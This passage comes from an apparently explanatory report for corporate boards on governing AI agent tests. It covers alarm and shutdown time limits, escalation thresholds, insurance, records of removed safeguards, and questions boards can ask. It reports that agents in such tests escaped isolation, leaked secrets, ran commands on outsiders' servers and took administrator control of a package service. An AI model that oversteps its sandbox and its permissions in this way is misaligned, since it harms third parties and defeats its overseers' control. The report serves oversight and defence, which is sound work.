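OpenAI staff let a suspicious run continue on 27 June, and the company has since set time limits for responding. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 11 July, more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server and the first commands that agents ran there. If the leak had raised an alarm, staff following these limits could have paused the work well before those commands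 ran.

A right to stop an agent is of little use without a technical means of stopping it. On 19 July OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the first alert to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs, and it did not fully block new ones until the next day. It is building tools to halt every run of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody responds to an alert. A board can ask how long a rehearsed shutdown took.

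AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert, but by then its agents had been active for more than three days. Spending on faster detection would probably have prevented more harm there than spending on faster shutdown.

### What should reach the board

Brown recommends written thresholds for escalation, so that staff don't overlook an ambiguous failure. Four events seem serious enough for the chair of the responsible committee to hear about within 24 hours:

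- An agent has entered an outsider's system without permission, or staff can't rule it out.
- An agent has gained administrator control of a system that other work depends on.
- Managers want to continue or restart a test against the advice of security staff.
- Somebody, or an agent, has altered or deleted the records of one of these events.

Under the second rule, OpenAI's committee would have heard about the package service on 5 July, two days before the tests resumed and six days before agents ran commands at Hugging Face. Directors might still have accepted the repair, but someone outside the response team would have had a reason to ask whether the agents could do it again.

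Less serious events can go into a quarterly report. Useful figures include how many environments failed an isolation check, how many alerts staff closed without stopping a run, and how long the last rehearsed shutdown took. Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of the oversight, so the report should come from security or internal audit, not only from the executives who need the test results.

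### Which losses to avoid, transfer or accept

A company should accept losses it can easily pay and can't cheaply prevent. In the scenarios above, that means the contained incident. Insuring against a $500,000 loss may cost more than it is worth, and much of the loss is staff time and delay, which a policy may not cover.

The risk of a $10 million data breach is better suited to transfer, through insurance and through promises from the evaluator or developer to cover losses. Because insurers have introduced exclusions, the board first needs written confirmation that the policy covers an agent's intrusion during a test. The company will still bear the loss of trust and some penalties, whatever the policy covers.

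The registry scenario is one to avoid. Suppose the company has $20 million of insurance and can raise another $50 million. Even if all $70 million went to the victims, they would bear $30 million of their $100 million clean-up costs, and the company would have nothing left for its own. The company can greatly reduce the chance of this by blocking uploads to public registries at the edge of the network, where a sandboxed agent can't change the rule. If a test needs real uploads, the company could build a private copy of the registry. If it can't, the board should be prepared to refuse the test.

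### Recording decisions to remove safeguards

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness. Alston & Bird also recommend keeping records of permissions, testing authorisations, prompts and approvals.

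A useful record can fit on one page. It would state which safeguards the team removed, why the team had to remove them for the test, what could go wrong, judging by known incidents, who tested the isolation, and when the approval expires. Without this record, a company may have to reconstruct its reasoning from chat messages years later, after the people who made the decision have left.

The same page can hurt the company badly. Suppose it records that agents have used a shared service to reach the internet before, and that the test will go ahead because of a release date. A claimant could use it to prove that the company foresaw the harm and put speed first. A claimant may even quote the word "hazardous" from board minutes in a complaint. Sending the document to a lawyer won't necessarily keep it private.

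On balance, a formal risk assessment is still worth keeping. Alerts, messages and transcripts will often show that staff knew of a danger even if nobody wrote an assessment, but only the assessment can show that they did something about it. It protects the company only if it records a response to each danger, such as a precaution, a reason why the remaining risk was acceptable, or a decision not to run the test. If staff complete the assessment and nobody acts on it, the company could be worse off than if it had no assessment.

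### How much evidence stands behind the guidance

The ASD guidance calls for human approval where mistakes could do serious damage, such as deleting critical records or letting data out of a network, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly tells government bodies to let people intervene before irreversible actions, and to document how staff should escalate problems. *Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow* (Magee, 2026) proposes a seven-part audit trail for agents that handle money, running from a register of models to a review of directors' insurance.

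This agreement reflects expert judgement more than measured results. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking companies for examples and best practices on securing agents (Federal Register, 2026). The ASD guidance tells organisations that, until security practices and standards mature, they should assume agents may behave unexpectedly.

Surveys show that boards have much left to do on AI oversight, but not which measures work. In NACD's 2025 survey of 211 respondents, more than 62% were setting aside board time for AI, but only 21% had audited where their companies used it, and about a quarter had put AI oversight into a committee's charter. The survey predates the intrusions, so boards may have done more since.

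The strongest evidence for particular controls comes from the developers' replays of their own failures. These support clear limits in the prompt and live monitors that can block an action. However, OpenAI and Anthropic designed those tests knowing what had gone wrong, and a control that stops last summer's attack may miss a new one. The evidence for the approval and reporting rules is even weaker, because they are inferred from a few incidents. A board should revise them as it learns from its own near misses.

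### Questions for three kinds of board

**A developer's board** (an evaluator's board could ask most of the same questions):

- Which tests are running without production safeguards today, and what can the agents in them reach, directly or through another service?
- Who last tried to break the isolation, and does that person answer to the team running the test?
- Which alerts did staff close this quarter without stopping the run, and why?
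- How would the company find out that its agent was inside somebody else's system if the victim didn't notice?
- Who can refuse a restart when a release is late?

**A deployer's board:**

- Where does the company use agents, including ones that staff set up themselves, and whose passwords do they hold?
- Which of their actions could nobody undo, and who approves those actions?
- For one important task, can staff reconstruct from the records what the agent was told, which accounts it used and whom it contacted?
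- Has the insurer confirmed in writing that the policy covers an authorised agent that exceeds its instructions?

**The board of a company that might be hit** has less control, because the agent belongs to somebody else. It can still make the company harder to enter and quicker to recover:

- What has the company left open to the internet that an agent could use against others? The Modal customer whose program became a launch point had published a service that let anyone run code on it without a password, as Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* explains.
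- Would its monitoring notice an attacker that tries thousands of things in a weekend?
- Could it analyse the attack if commercial AI models refused to help? Bloch notes that safety filters blocked Hugging Face's forensic queries, and that it switched to an openly downloadable model on its own machines.
- Does somebody read the security contact address every day? When Anthropic published its July report, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations its models had entered.
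- Would staff record their hours and costs from the first day, in case the company later makes a claim?
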